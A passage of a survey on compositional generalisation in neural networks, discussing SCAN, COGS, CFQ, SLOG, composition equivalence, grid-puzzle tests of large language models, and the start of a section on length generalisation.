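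High scores on SCAN also need careful interpretation. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Jump to better conclusions* that the next action depends on the command and hardly ever on the previous actions. A network could therefore step through the command, translating as it goes. To test this, they removed the connections that feed a network its own previous output. Without them, a simple recurrent network still scored 100% on the random split and scored 92.0% on "turn left", compared with 81.1% for the intact network, although the scores varied a lot between runs.

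They then reversed the task, so the network had to recover a command from a sequence of actions. Four left turns could come from "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so a network that has written "turn opposite" must retain those words to finish the command correctly. On this task, the cut network's accuracy fell to 61.1% on the random split and 18.6% on "turn left".

Bastings and colleagues conclude that a good SCAN score doesn't establish strong generalisation. They are right if the score is meant to predict performance on tasks such as translation, where each output word constrains the next. Their conclusion is weaker as a criticism of SCAN itself, because SCAN's rules do work phrase by phrase, and a network that translated every phrase correctly in this way would have learned them.

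Bastings and colleagues also found that training details matter. Lake and Baroni had trained a network on English–French translations that included the sentence "I am daxy", and it translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy" correctly. Bastings and colleagues used attention and stopped training when validation accuracy was highest, and their network got 70.8% right.

### How training settings changed the results for transformers

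Transformers also scored poorly on such tests at first, but many of those scores came from settings that researchers had copied from machine translation. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) changed the settings and kept the same data. On PCFG SET, training for about nine times as long was enough to raise the transformer's systematicity score from 72% to 87% and its productivity score from 50% to 65%.

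Two changes to the architecture raised the scores further, to 96% and 85%. One was to use the same weights in every layer. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so a network that has learned to reverse a string in one layer has to learn the operation again for each depth at which it may occur. The other change was to encode the distance between two tokens instead of each token's absolute position, which matters when test sequences extend past the positions seen in training.

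The different versions scored almost the same on held-out data from the training distribution, close to 100% on most of the datasets. Developers commonly chose their settings by that score, so they could not tell when they had picked a version that generalised badly. On COGS, the dataset of sentences and logical formulas, switching off a rule that ended training early alone raised accuracy on new combinations from 35% to 65%.

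These changes also exposed a flaw in SCAN's length split. With the original training limit of 22 actions, the improved transformers still scored only 20%. When the limit was 26, the version with shared weights scored 100%. Csordás and colleagues point out that the lower limit removes some combinations of words from the training set entirely, and that examples with these combinations make up 80% of the test set. The original split therefore tests new combinations and longer answers at once, so we can't tell from a low score which of the two caused the errors.

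### Least-to-most prompting

With large language models, researchers can explain SCAN in the prompt instead of training a model on it. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3's code-davinci-002 14 examples. It got 16.7% of the length split right when the examples contained only commands and answers, and 16.2% when they also included intermediate reasoning.

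Least-to-most prompting adds a stage before this, in which the model, guided by eight further examples, breaks a command into smaller ones. For "look around right thrice and walk", these are "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The model then translates them in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next. Accuracy on the length split rose to 99.7%, with 13 errors. In six of them the model misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", and in the other seven it translated "after" as if it were "and".

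The model could evidently apply SCAN's rules, since its score rose from 16.7% to 99.7% with the same weights. But the researchers had chosen the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every command and had shown the model how to break commands into parts. They also let it write "LOOK" * 2 for a repeated action and expanded the expressions with a script, so it rarely had to produce a long sequence. The model had to follow rules it was given in a convenient form, while the recurrent networks had to discover them from thousands of commands.

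### Learning to learn new words

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) proposes a way to train the missing ability directly, called meta-learning for compositionality. The network, a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, trains on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented language. The input includes study examples, which might show that "dax" means a red circle, "lug" a blue circle, and "dax fep" three red circles. The network then has to answer a query such as "lug fep" (three blue circles). Because "fep" means something else in the next episode, the network has to work out its meaning from the examples rather than memorise it. The weights stay fixed at test time.

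Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of task to 25 people, who saw 14 study examples and answered 10 queries. The participants' answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time, which lends some support to the view that people aren't perfectly systematic. The network's sampled answers followed the rules 82.4% of the time. On queries whose answers were longer than any in the study examples, people followed the rules 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%.

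This closeness is less remarkable than it looks, because the researchers deliberately added human-like errors to the training answers, at about the rate people made them. The network's top-ranked answer to each query is a better measure of its ability, and in the most systematic of ten training runs, all of these answers were correct.

On SCAN, the researchers created the episodes by shuffling the meanings of words. The error rate on the "jump" split fell to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same architecture with ordinary training. On the length split the error rate was still 100%.

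Critics question how much the network learned beyond its training episodes. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a set of operations that had already occurred in training, if you ignore which words and colours stood for what. The network also failed on some episodes. In the worst, where it got 41% correct, it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice", apparently because the only example of the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice". Goodale and Mascarenhas report that the network does poorly on rules even slightly outside the range it was trained on. They add that even correct behaviour wouldn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of why we find only systematic minds.

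Lake and Baroni concede that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its queries are new, but does not help with unfamiliar kinds of episodes.

The 2023 results support Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that a network's architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity, since the same architecture failed on "jump" under ordinary training and succeeded under a different training regime. They also suggest a possibility that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not consider in 1988: a learner may become systematic by practising systematic generalisation. It is unclear whether people do so, because, as Lake and Baroni admit, no child learns language from a stream of thousands of invented grammars.

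### A circuit that composes

A network could pass these tests in many ways. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied how one network solves a similar task. They trained a smaller transformer on 10,000 episodes of the task, and it got 94% of 2,000 new episodes right. They traced its computation through its attention heads, the separate attention operations within each layer.

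In one episode the study examples say that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. The question is "A S B". The network finds the answer in three steps:

1. It converts the example's colours into positions. Pink belongs to D, the third symbol of "B S D", and blue belongs to B, the first. The pattern is therefore third, first, third.
2. It attaches the new symbols to those positions. In "A S B" the first symbol is A, which is red, and the third is B, which is blue.
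3. It reads off the pattern with the new colours: blue, red, blue.

Some heads link each colour in the example to its symbol and to S, and comparing the two places gives the symbol's position. Other heads copy each symbol's position in the question onto its colour. Another head then steps through the example's pattern, and the output head picks the colour whose position matches.

To test this account, the researchers swapped the position information for the two symbols in the question. The output head should then favour the wrong colour if it matches positions, and it did. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, but random shuffles of the positions didn't produce the same systematic shift. The drop was partial because other heads do similar work.

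The network apparently has no representation of what S means, since linear probes could not identify the function from any of the activations examined. The circuit copies a pattern of positions from the example and fills it with new content, so it works for functions that were not in its training data. This is close to Smolensky's separation of roles from fillers, although here the separation came from training rather than design.

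The circuit is also brittle. In training, the function symbol always came second, and when the researchers moved it to the front, writing "S A B" for "A S B", accuracy dropped to chance. The network had learned a procedure that generalises across the symbols filling the positions but depends completely on where the function symbol stands. Tang and colleagues found a similar circuit in a second network with more layers and longer functions, but it is not known whether large language models contain anything like it.

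### SCAN and current language models

Small transformers that learn SCAN from its own training data still fail. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports zero accuracy on the "jump" split for two-layer transformers, under every schedule the researchers tried for penalising large weights. On the length split, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) finds that accuracy falls as the answers get longer under both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives higher scores, particularly on the shortest test answers. Training on other material can work much better than training on SCAN. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes MIRAGE, a system that scored 99.59% on the full set of SCAN commands after training on randomly generated grammars.

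These results are weak evidence of what the largest chatbots do with a plain prompt. In 2023 Lake and Baroni still considered systematicity at least an open question for GPT-4, based on preliminary experiments. But code-davinci-002, an older and weaker model, reached 99.7% on the hardest lengths once it had a good way to divide up the commands. The models of 2026 are therefore unlikely to have trouble following SCAN's rules.

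A perfect SCAN score from a recent language model would be hard to interpret. SCAN has been public since 2018, along with its grammar and many papers that explain it, so a model may have learned the rules from its training text. "Jump" and "twice" are also ordinary English words that appear together many times in that text, so the "jump" split no longer tests whether the model can combine them for the first time. A better test would use invented words whose meanings change from one episode to the next, as in the 2023 study.

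## New sentence structures: COGS, CFQ, SLOG and the validity of compositional tests

SCAN's grammar can join two commands with "and" or "after", but it allows hardly any nesting. English nests phrases all the time. "The cake on the table" can go wherever "the cake" can, and "the table" can be expanded to "the table in the kitchen". Someone who knows the grammar can therefore understand sentence structures they have never seen, as well as new words in familiar structures. Three datasets, COGS, CFQ and SLOG, test whether a model can do the same by having it translate English into a formal language that makes the meaning explicit.

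### COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, generated English sentences from a grammar and paired each one with a logical form, a formula that specifies who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁).

The subscripts are word positions, counting from zero, so x₁ is the cat and x₂ is the event of smiling. The second half of the formula makes the cat the agent of that event, the one who does it. "A hedgehog ate the cake" also has a theme, the thing the event happens to:

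∗cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

The asterisk stands for "the".

The COGS training set has 24,155 examples and deliberately leaves gaps. The generalisation set tests these gaps with 1,000 sentences for each of 21 cases. Eighteen of the cases are lexical, which means the model has seen both the word and the structure in training, but not together. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, and the model has to interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". In a harder case, the model has seen "cobra" only as an agent and has to identify the cobra as the theme in "The cobra froze", because the subject of "froze" undergoes the freezing.

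The other three cases are structural, because the shape of the sentence is new:

- In training, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the test they modify subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned".
- Training sentences put clauses inside clauses at most two deep. Test sentences go from three to twelve deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced".
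- The same limits apply to strings of prepositional phrases, such as "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor".

Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer and two recurrent networks from scratch. All of them got 96–99% of the ordinary test set right, but only 16–35% of the generalisation set. They scored at or near zero on the structural cases. The few successes were prepositional phrases nested exactly three deep, with outputs no longer than those in training. The networks did almost as badly at depths of three to five, which people can understand, as at greater depths. In 90.3% of the errors on deep sentences, the network ended the output too early, and only 0.5% of the errors had the right structure with wrong position numbers. A transformer five times larger did no better. Showing each critical word in 100 training sentences instead of one helped a lot with the lexical cases,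 but there is no equivalent fix for the structural ones.

Later models score much higher on COGS as a whole, but the overall score can be misleading. A model that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 18/21, or about 86%. In the runs by Sun and colleagues, the pretrained transformer T5 scored 82.9%, which it could have reached without any structural generalisation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates. The circuit that Tang, Lake and Jazayeri traced similarly copies a pattern of positions and fills it with new colours.

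### CFQ and compound divergence

Kim and Linzen chose by hand which constructions to withhold. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, wanted to measure how much the combinations in a test differ from those in training. Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The model has to translate each question into SPARQL, a language for querying databases. "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 replaces a person's name, becomes `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`.

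A program generated the questions from 443 rules (SCAN needs 38) and recorded which rules it applied to each. The rules are the atoms, and their combinations are the compounds. For example, the training questions might be "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Both sets contain the same atoms equally often, but the compounds differ because the verbs have swapped question patterns.

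To measure this, Keysers and colleagues compare two frequency distributions P and Q with the Chernoff coefficient,

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α),

which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. If V is the training set, W the test set, and F_A and F_C the frequencies of atoms and compounds, then

atom divergence D_A = 1 − C₀.₅(F_A(V)‖F_A(W)),
compound divergence D_C = 1 − C₀.₁(F_C(V)‖F_C(W)).

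The exponent is smaller for compounds because it matters most whether a compound appears in the training set at all. A compound that makes up half of the test set but only 1% of the training set adds 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.34, to the coefficient, compared with 0.5 if it made up half of both sets. With an exponent of 0.5, it would add only 0.07.

A greedy algorithm then assigns questions to the two sets, keeping atom divergence at 0.02 or less while raising compound divergence as far as it can, to about 0.7 for CFQ. Splitting the questions by query length gives a compound divergence of only 0.18. On random splits, a transformer, a variant that reuses its layers and a recurrent network all scored above 97%. On the maximum-divergence splits they scored 17.9%, 18.9% and 14.9%, although they had about 96,000 training questions. A common error was to leave something out. For example, when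 translating "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", the best system left out "female".

Between these extremes, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for 11–22%. This trend is more informative than the low scores, because all the splits use the same 443 rules in nearly the same proportions, and a model that had learned those rules would do equally well on every split. The accuracy of these models depended on how many of the combinations were familiar.

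Kim and Linzen object that a split like CFQ's need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. When a model fails on COGS, researchers can name the construction it failed on, but a low CFQ score shows only that the model did poorly on a test with many unfamiliar combinations.

### SLOG

Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023), in *SLOG*, kept the COGS format and filled the generalisation set with structural cases, 17 of them. Several involve what linguists call a gap. In "The dog that Max saw ran", nothing follows "saw", yet the dog is what Max saw. The logical form has to give the dog a role in both events:

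∗dog(x₁); dog.nmod(x₁, x₄) AND see.agent(x₄, Max) AND see.theme(x₄, x₁) AND run.agent(x₅, x₁).

| What changes | Cases | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nesting | 6 | Ava believed that Emma said that a fish froze | The same pattern with five to twelve levels, or with three |
| Place of a modified phrase | 4 | Noah saw the cat that froze | The cat that froze smiled |
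| Place of the gap | 2 | What did Emma see? | Who did Noah give the cake to? |
| Kind of question | 5 | What did the cat see? (Embedded clauses occur only in statements) | What did Emma say that the cat found? |

The training data contain nesting up to two deep and exactly four deep, so the test sentences at depth three are no longer than those the model has already handled. This separates trouble with structure from trouble with length, because length cannot explain a failure at depth three. A transformer trained from scratch got 98.7% of the prepositional phrases right at that depth, but none of the centre-embedded sentences, in which one clause interrupts another, as in "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held".

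Overall, the transformer trained from scratch scored 27.1%, T5 scored 40.6%, and LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, scored 40.1%. The AM-Parser, which represents sentence structure explicitly, scored 70.8%. The transformers tended to repeat sequences that were frequent in training and to wrongly attach verbs to nearby nouns.

### What the systems that do well on SLOG build in

In the AM-Parser, a neural network assigns each word a type, and a hand-written algebra combines the types into a meaning. The network doesn't have to learn how phrases combine, and the AM-Parser scores at least 99% on all six tests of depth. But its algebra cannot express two of the other constructions, and it scores zero on both.

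*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) replaced the algebra with types from combinatory categorial grammar, which record which side of a word the phrases it combines with must be on. A transitive verb such as "saw" has the type (S\NP)/NP, which means it combines with a noun phrase (NP) on its right, then one on its left, to form a sentence (S). A modifier such as "on the table" has the type NP\NP, so it combines with a noun phrase on its left to form a larger noun phrase, which can be a subject or an object. "The cake on the table burned" therefore needs no rule beyond those for "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The neural part only chooses among 26 types for each word, and a fixed parser does the rest.

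| Test | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Learned local rules | Directed types, BERT | Directed types, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested clauses, depth 5–12 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 17.7 | 64.8 |
| Centre embedding, depth 5–12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 99.3 |
| Prepositional phrase on the subject | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Relative clause on the subject | 0.2 | 29.5 | 55.8 | 4.7 | 61.9 | 52.0 |
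| Relative clause with indirect-object gap | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| Question about an embedded clause | 24.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.4 | 84.7 |
| All 17 cases (%) | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 90.7 |

BERT and DeBERTa are pretrained networks that supply the word representations. With BERT, the directed types score an average of 29.9 points higher than the AM-Parser, which also uses BERT, on the four modifier tests and the relative clauses with an indirect-object gap, and 31.9 points lower on the six tests of depth. Wei takes this as evidence that direction itself is responsible. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the two systems also differ in their decoders, their training and the number of types, and Wei concedes that nobody can remove direction from the grammar to check. The results also vary widely between training runs, with a standard deviation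 of about 35 points around a mean of 17.7% on deeply nested clauses.

The column of learned local rules comes from Wei (2026), *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*. Every word uses the same learned rule to update its state repeatedly from its own state and those of its two neighbours, until the sentence is reduced to its main word. The rule is learned, but the grammar still comes from the training targets, which are categorial types and the successive stages of a correct parse. Fixed code again turns the types into a logical form.

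This system's average score conceals large differences between grammatical patterns. It scored 41.4% on questions containing a modified phrase, but Wei sorted the 1,000 sentences by pattern and found that it got every sentence right in six patterns and every sentence wrong in four. It succeeded on questions like "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?" and failed on those like "What did a mouse award to a girl?", where the question asks about an object and the phrase that normally follows the verb is missing. Wei attributes the failures to a lack of questions and relative clauses in the training data. According to Li and colleagues, however, the training set includes simple examples of both, such as "What did Emma see?", so the explanation needs revising, although the pattern of failures is clear.

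Training can also strengthen the bias towards structure without a built-in parser. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) trains T5 further to rearrange sentences according to their syntax. Two versions of this method raised accuracy on centre embedding at depth five or more by 8 and 14 points. T5 otherwise fails this test completely, so the gain is real, but it is much smaller than the gain from a built-in grammar. The high scores on SLOG are therefore evidence that the transformers lacked rules for combining phrases, but they do not establish that a network can discover those rules from pairs of sentences and formulas.

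### Fair and unfair tasks

A model can fail one of these tests because it learned the wrong generalisation or because the training data did not determine the right one. Geiger, Cases and colleagues, in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, call a test fair if the training data are sufficient to support the generalisation it requires. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts argued in 2025 that a hard COGS task is unfair by this definition, because the training data leave its target ambiguous or contradict it.

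The sentences with modified subjects illustrate how that can happen. Two rules fit every training sentence:

1. Any noun phrase can take a prepositional phrase.
2. Only an object can take a prepositional phrase.

Kim and Linzen expect the first rule, and suggest that children learn it without hearing modifiers in every position. But the COGS training set doesn't favour it over the second. The two rules agree on all the training data, as the counter and the lookup table did on five-move walks.

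The training data can even be evidence against the intended rule. If subjects could take modifiers as freely as objects do, some of the 24,000 training sentences should contain a modified subject, but none does. A learner that treats absence as evidence would conclude that the construction is ungrammatical. People seem to need some inference of this kind. English speakers say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", although "gave" allows both, and they learn this without being given a list of forbidden sentences. Kim and Linzen acknowledge that COGS tests only whether a model extends a pattern, not whether it avoids extending the pattern too far.

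The format of the answers adds a separate difficulty. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the logical forms that strongly affect scores and argues that they undermine COGS as a test of meaning. Word numbering shows how a format can cause errors. The logical form for "Noah ate the cake on the plate" contains the term cake.nmod.on(x₃, x₆), because "cake" is word 3 and "plate" is word 6, counting from 0. For "The cake on the table burned", the term is cake.nmod.on(x₁, x₄). In training, a modified noun never has an index as low as 1, so a model that understood the sentence might still not produce the correct logical form.

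For SLOG, Li and colleagues addressed both problems by adding standalone noun phrases to the training data, 100 with prepositional phrases, such as "the cat on the table", and 100 with relative clauses. These phrases put modified nouns at early positions and suggest that modifiers aren't limited to objects. T5 still got only 0.8% of the sentences with a prepositional phrase on the subject right, and LLaMA 28.9%. The 200 phrases are weak evidence because they make up only 0.6% of the training data, but ambiguity is no longer enough to explain the errors. On the original COGS, a score of zero on modified subjects is better described as a bias that differs from an English speaker's than as a failure to learn what the data contained.

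### Whether the benchmarks agree

If these datasets all measure compositional generalisation, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun and colleagues checked this on 18 splits of four datasets, using six modelling approaches: two recurrent networks, a transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained models T5 and BART, and a system designed for compositional tasks. For each of the 153 pairs of splits, they computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two splits rank the models identically, −1 if the rankings are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

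The average was 0.22, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits exceeded 0.7. If there are no ties, an average of 0.22 means that two splits put a given pair of models in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some disagreement comes from chance differences between training runs, but comparing each split with itself across runs gave an average of 0.76.

How well BART seems to generalise depends heavily on which compositional test is used. On the COGS generalisation set it scores 78.6%, close to T5's 82.9%. On SCAN's "jump" split it scores only 0.4%, while T5 scores 95.0%.

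Agreement between two splits depended little on whether they used the same definition of compositionality, for example by both testing longer outputs, and more on whether they came from the same dataset. Splits of the two human-written datasets agreed fairly well (0.54), while synthetic splits agreed much less with one another (0.22) and least with human-written ones (0.19). Controlling which words appeared in the test also improved agreement, perhaps because pretrained models have already learned some words well.

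The comparison covers only six approaches, and on several SCAN splits most of them score around 1%, so their ranking there means little. Even so, the result rules out the common practice of treating a high score on one benchmark, such as SCAN or COGS, as a measure of general compositional ability.

### New sequences that compute old functions

A test can also be too easy without anyone noticing. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that a new combination of parts sometimes does the same thing as an old one. In SCAN, for example, "turn around left" and "turn opposite left twice" produce the same actions.

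Their tasks apply a sequence of functions, or modules, to a string of letters. The input names the modules and gives the string, and the model has to produce the result. Two sequences F and F′ are composition equivalent over a set S of strings if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. All the sequences equivalent to F form its class,

[F]_S = {F′ : F′(x) = F(x) for all x in S}.

The degree of shared equivalence between training and test is the fraction of test sequences whose class also contains a training sequence.

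Three of the modules make a good example. "Sort" puts letters in alphabetical order, "filter" keeps only the vowels, and "mode" returns the commonest letter, choosing the alphabetically first if there is a tie. Here is every order of the three, with the result after each step:

| Order | banana | pepper |
|---|---|---|
| filter, sort, mode | aaa, aaa, a | ee, ee, e |
| filter, mode, sort | aaa, a, a | ee, e, e |
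| sort, filter, mode | aaabnn, aaa, a | eepppr, ee, e |
| sort, mode, filter | aaabnn, a, a | eepppr, p, blank |
| mode, sort, filter | a, a, a | p, p, blank |
| mode, filter, sort | a, a, a | p, blank, blank |

For "banana", all six orders give the same answer because the most common letter is a vowel. For "pepper", the answer depends only on whether filtering comes before mode, since sorting never affects the result. Filtering before mode gives the most common vowel, while applying mode first gives a consonant, which the filter then deletes.

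Suppose a model trains on "filter, sort, mode" with only the final answers. It can learn to return the most common vowel without learning any of the three modules. When the test presents "sort, filter, mode", which was not in training, the model only has to map it to the function it has already learned. That function also gives the right answer for "mode, sort, filter" on strings like "banana", where the most common letter is a vowel.

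### Direct models fall to near zero

Pruthi and colleagues built two datasets to measure how much this matters. In the uniform dataset, the modules are six random one-to-one tables that replace each letter with another. Two different sequences of these tables almost never produce the same replacement, and a check on 1,000 strings found no duplicates. The diverse dataset has six string operations: sort, filter and mode, plus "shift" (move each letter one forward in the alphabet), "union" (drop repeated letters) and "concatenate" (join two strings). Many different sequences of these operations give the same result, at least for some inputs.

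The models were small transformers trained from scratch. Some were direct models, which output only the final string, and others were step-by-step models, which also output the result of each module. The test sequences were the same length as the training sequences. All the models learned the training sequences and applied them to new strings with 90–100% accuracy.

On new sequences in the uniform dataset, direct models scored zero at every length from two to six modules, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. A direct model can fit the training data by memorising a separate 26-letter table for each sequence. A new sequence requires it to apply one basic table to the output of another, which the direct models never learned to do. Padding the sequences with an "identity" module that does nothing made the direct models nearly perfect too. "Identity, A, B" and "A, identity, B" are different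 sequences but the same function, so the random split had put one version of most functions into training.

In the diverse dataset, the researchers controlled the overlap. They ran every sequence of six modules on 1,000 strings and linked any two that gave the same answer on at least 1% of them. Then they assigned whole groups of linked sequences to either training or test. Direct models scored 4% on this split, compared with 70% when every test sequence had a related sequence in training.

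The results with other thresholds justify using one as low as 1%. When the researchers linked only sequences that agreed on at least 95% of strings, direct models scored 84% even though there was supposedly no overlap. Removing near-duplicates from a test set is therefore not enough, because a model can get a good score from many partial matches.

Such loose groups could also separate the modules themselves, for instance by leaving one of them rare in training, and Pruthi and colleagues accept that equivalence and the distribution of modules are not independent. The uniform dataset largely addresses this concern, because a random split there spreads the modules fairly evenly and the direct models still score zero. Larger networks with 12 layers showed similar trends, and the effect of shared groups also appeared in a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters.

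Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test composition is truly new only if it computes a function that no training composition computes. By this standard, many positive results for direct models may come from the way the test was built. This is a reasonable suspicion, but establishing it for each earlier study would require counting the equivalences in its dataset. Recognising an equivalent sequence can also show some understanding, as when a programmer sees that two programs do the same thing. But a model can also produce the right answer by ignoring the order of the module names, and we cannot tell the two apart from accuracy alone.

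### Module coverage

Step-by-step models have a weakness of their own, which concerns where the modules occur. For each position j in the sequence, Pruthi and colleagues compare how often each module appears there in training and in the test, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). The position-wise coverage shift is the average over all k positions:

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ D_KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ)).

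Tⱼ is the module at position j. A second measure, D_pair, applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring modules. Suppose two modules each fill the first position half the time in training, but 90% and 10% of the time in the test. That position then contributes 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If a module appears in a position in the test that it never occupied in training, the divergence is infinite.

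Accuracy fell steadily as the position-wise shift grew, in both step-by-step and direct models. A step-by-step model may sort a string correctly when "sort" is the third module but fail when it is the first. Models that encode each token's absolute position lost more accuracy than those that encode distances between tokens, particularly on the uniform dataset. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that relative positions help a transformer reuse what it has learned.

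The two problems make each other worse. Accuracy fell faster on the diverse dataset, and Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that equivalent sequences encourage. Shifts in neighbouring pairs did little harm on the uniform dataset unless some pairs were missing from training. The near-perfect results of step-by-step models on random splits therefore depend partly on training data in which every module appears everywhere.

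### Programs and grids

Real programs have equivalents too, since a programmer can compute the Fibonacci numbers recursively or with a loop. In one task from LiveCodeBench, a public coding benchmark, the model reads a program and predicts its output, and the programs include several implementations of the same function. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a pretrained model with eight billion parameters, on some of these programs and tested it on others. Fine-tuning raised accuracy substantially when the fine-tuning set contained other implementations of the tested functions, but only slightly when it contained none. The number of fine-tuning examples was the same in each case, and replacing the function names with random strings did not change the pattern.

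The model did reasonably well on the function distanceTraveled only after seeing other implementations of it, but it improved on minLength without seeing any. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that minLength may resemble another function in the set. They also note that real implementations differ in length and in the libraries they use, so equivalence may not be the only cause of the gains. The experiment is best read as a warning about coding scores in general, because a program's text can be new even when the model has trained on other programs that compute the same thing.

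For more recent language models, the evidence on new compositions comes mainly from puzzles on coloured grids. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that places objects on a grid and applies a sequence of transformations to them, such as "move up" followed by "rotate by 90 degrees", drawn from a set of 28. The model has to produce the entire resulting grid correctly.

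Small networks trained from scratch on 100,000 examples learned single transformations almost perfectly. The researchers then trained them on single transformations and some pairs, and tested them on new pairs of the same transformations. The best architecture got 81.0% of the grids right for familiar pairs and 0.1% for new ones. The other three scored zero on new pairs. The networks still got 79–90% right when the grid had three or four objects instead of one or two. They often carried out a transformation from training, such as moving an object right, when told to move it up.

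With large language models, the researchers put five solved examples in the prompt and asked for a sixth. They sent about 50 prompts per condition, once each. With the transformations named in plain English, the numbers of perfect grids were:

| Model | Sequence already in the examples | New pair, single steps also shown | New pair, only pairs shown | Longer new sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 39/50 | 14/50 | 11/50 | 24/50 |
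| o3 | 19/50 | 4/50 | 0/50 | 6/50 |
| DeepSeek-R1T2 | 8/50 | 0/50 | 0/50 | 1/50 |
| Grok-code-fast-1 | 7/48 | 0/47 | 0/48 | 2/50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1/50 | 0/50 | 0/50 | 0/49 |

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues interpret these results as a fundamental gap in reasoning that scale does not close. The drop from the first column to the next two is large for every model that could do the task at all. The first column measures something easier, because a model can copy a whole transformation from the examples without breaking it into parts. But the claim about scale goes too far. Gemini 3 Pro solved 14 new pairs while three of the other models solved none, and stronger models have appeared since. It also did better on longer new sequences than on new pairs, which is odd if novelty is the main obstacle. Each condition used only five combinations of transformations, so some conditions may have had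 harder combinations.

In a second version, the researchers replaced the names with codes such as "t1" and "t2". Gemini 3 Pro then solved 18 of 50 new pairs when the examples included single transformations, but 4 of 49 when they included only pairs. The pairs-only test may be unfair, because five examples of paired transformations might not determine what "t1" does on its own. In that case, even a solver that composed perfectly would have to guess.

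## Applying a learned rule to longer inputs

Length generalisation means applying a learned rule correctly to inputs longer than any in training. It is a good test because many rules don't change with length. For walks on the line, the counter is right at any length, while the lookup table can fail as soon as a walk exceeds its training length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, describe column addition without carrying as one operation repeated at every place. Adding 342 and 117 takes three such steps, and adding two thirty-digit numbers takes thirty. A table of sums has to grow a hundredfold for every extra digit, and it has no entries beyond its training data.

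Longer inputs can also contain new combinations of words, which made results on SCAN's length split hard to interpret. Researchers therefore often use strings built from only two or three distinct symbols, so that little is new except the length.

### Majority and parity

Transformers can behave very differently on two tasks that use strings of bits. In the majority task, the model has to determine whether a string has more 1s than 0s, and in the parity task, whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

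| String | 1s and 0s | Majority | Single flips that change it | Parity | Single flips that change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10110 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 3 of 5 | odd | 5 of 5 |
| 1011011101 | 7 and 3 | 1 | 0 of 10 | odd | 10 of 10 |

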